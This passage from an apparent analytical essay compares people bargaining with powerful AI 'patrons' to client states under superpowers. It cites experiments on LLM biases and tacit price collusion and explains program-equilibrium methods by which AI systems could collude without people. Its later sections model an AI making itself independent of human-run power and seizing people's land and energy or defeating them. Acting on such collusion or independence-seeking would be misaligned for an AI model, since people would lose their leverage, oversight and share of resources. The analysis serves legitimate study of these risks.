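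*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested attachment to past spending more directly, by repeating a classic experiment in which people put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, learned how the division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. Unlike people, it gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself, an average of $4.65 million, than to one a predecessor had chosen, which got $5.18 million.

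The result changed with the setting. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they stuck with the failing division in 99.2 percent of cases, compared with 46.2 percent when one copy decided and the other advised. A patron made up of many AI systems might therefore stay with a bad client longer than one system would. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades and was going through a divorce. It gave that division about 69 percent of a $50 million budget, though the executive also had a financial motive because he held stock options tied to the division.

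In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Bose also ran a famous conformity experiment on the model, in which people often agree with a group's obviously wrong answer. The model agreed with the group in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and in none when it did not. Some apparently human weaknesses may therefore arise because the model is imitating the results of a test it knows about, or treating the test's name as an instruction, so a client could not count on them elsewhere.

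Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models on questions they had to answer by searching documents. Some trials began with a record of ten searches down a dead end, and others with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. The dead-end record made eight of nine models less likely to try a more promising approach. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven. Whether the prompt described the failed work as the model's own or somebody else's made no detectable difference.

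An AI patron that keeps helping a client seems to be continuing a pattern more than protecting its pride. A client might therefore benefit from a long record of earlier help, but only while that record was in the system's context. The patron could escape this influence by giving the decision to a copy that had not seen the record.

Xiao and Yu's other results suggest that a client might do better by influencing what the patron believes, as Chiang's government tried to do with its figures for supplies on Quemoy. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, accuracy fell by more than 40 points in two OpenAI models, while three of Anthropic's models showed no detectable effect. Since models available in the same year differed this much, later systems may well lack this weakness.

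Pricing experiments test whether rival AI systems would collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who let language models set prices for competing firms. The models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into a model's reasoning, it set higher prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by the older GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and prices averaged 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level.

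The number and variety of AI systems seem to matter a great deal. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient language models, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion, because the algorithm could not interpret the model's cooperative pricing. If bargaining with AI patrons resembles a market, people would want at least five patrons of different designs, because two or three similar ones might compete very little.

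### Programs that can read each other's code

AI systems might also be able to make kinds of agreements that governments cannot. Moscow could not see how Beijing would decide the next year, but one program may be able to read another's code before either acts. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004 and called a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium.

Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a side that defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. If they play once, both defect. Now let each side submit a program that receives the other's code. The simplest useful program cooperates if the other code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this program CliqueBot. If both sides submit it, both get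 3. If one side submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the side that switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change, and their agreement is binding without a court or a second round.

According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the same method can support every bargain that gives each side at least what it could secure on its own. These are the same bargains that endlessly repeated play can support.

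But CliqueBot breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a version written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other. A sturdier program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to cooperate first.

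A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then one can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So the theorem applies, and programs with enough room to search do find a proof and cooperate.

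*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers a simpler approach, in which each program usually simulates the other and copies its action. With a small probability, each program instead cooperates without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain runs for 20 steps on average.

Rival AI patrons could use such programs to agree on terms without involving people. Suppose two patrons each value people's work at 10. If they compete for it, they bid their offers up to nearly 10. Both would do better by offering 1 and sharing the work, but each would be tempted to offer 2 and take all of it. If they can read each other's programs, each can see a plan to offer 2 in advance and match it, so neither gains by offering more and people get 1.

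Real AI systems might know less about each other than this. Most are neural networks, which contain billions of numbers that are hard to interpret even with access to all of them. Duclaux and colleagues, who regard collusion between AI systems as a danger, therefore studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other, so even incomplete knowledge might help AI patrons collude.

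Readable programs could also make an AI patron's promises to people more believable than Nixon's secret promises to Thieu. The patron could let people inspect the program that would carry out its promise. They would need help understanding it, probably from another AI system they trusted. They would also have to confirm that the patron was running that program and could not replace it later.

People could not easily offer the same proof in return. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions as commitment devices that others can read, but courts reinterpret them and voters change them. The patron would also have no reason to make a believable promise unless it wanted something from people.

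### Who runs the power supply

Suppose an AI patron runs on electricity from power stations that people operate, and people ask for a share of its medical discoveries. The patron would lose 15 in total by agreeing, and 100 if it lost the electricity. It sees a 30 percent chance that the operators will stop work if it refuses, so refusing carries an expected loss of 30, and it agrees.

But the patron may come to doubt that 30 percent, because a general stoppage of electricity could hurt people more than it hurt the patron. The patron would take the danger more seriously if the stoppage affected mainly its own supply, or if the operators had grievances that no government could settle.

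The patron could also make itself independent by building automated power stations. If they cost 40, the patron loses less by agreeing to the demand. If the cost falls to 12 and leaves only a 1 percent chance of losing power, the expected loss is 13, which is less than the 15 it would lose by agreeing, so the patron builds. It might build even sooner, since the stations would also protect it in later disputes. People would therefore do better to ask for things the patron can hand over immediately than for promises about later years.

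Now suppose machines already run the power supply and repair themselves. If people stopped work, the patron would lose only 2, so it would not give up 15 even if it were certain they would stop.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people might still be able to sell their labor. They imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it loses chip time whenever it directs a repair robot. It would rather have people maintain its servers in exchange for energy or vaccine formulas, which it can easily spare. But if energy is its scarcest resource, people are a burden, because they need energy to live and use more of it than the AI would to do the same work. The AI would then do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

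Even when chips are scarce, being worth hiring may not protect people. Suppose a worker saves the patron 500 but lives on land and energy that would be worth 600 to it in other uses. Both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but the patron does better still by taking the land and energy. People would keep them only if law, force or the patron's concern for people stopped the patron from taking them.

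### A patron that needs nothing

The comparison with states fails most seriously when an AI patron needs nothing from its clients. Washington and Moscow bargained with weak allies because they had no easier way to get what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no such reason to bargain. It could defeat people with almost no losses or risk and do every useful job itself, so a client would gain nothing from bargaining skill.

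They reply that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before this was true, because war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each side more.

This reply gives more reason to hope for peace than for influence. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning the same war, it could expect to get 76 percent of all resources, while people could expect only 4 percent. Both would still gain from a peaceful division, but people might have to accept little more than 4 percent. They could lose most of their leverage well before the AI had any reason to attack.

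The methods of client states would therefore be relevant when AI systems are strong enough to set terms but still need people for something. Nobody knows whether there will be such a period or how long it would last. Once the systems no longer needed people, people would have to rely on whatever concern for them the systems' training had produced. Anything people received would then be a gift by Baldwin's test, and they would have little influence over how long it continued.
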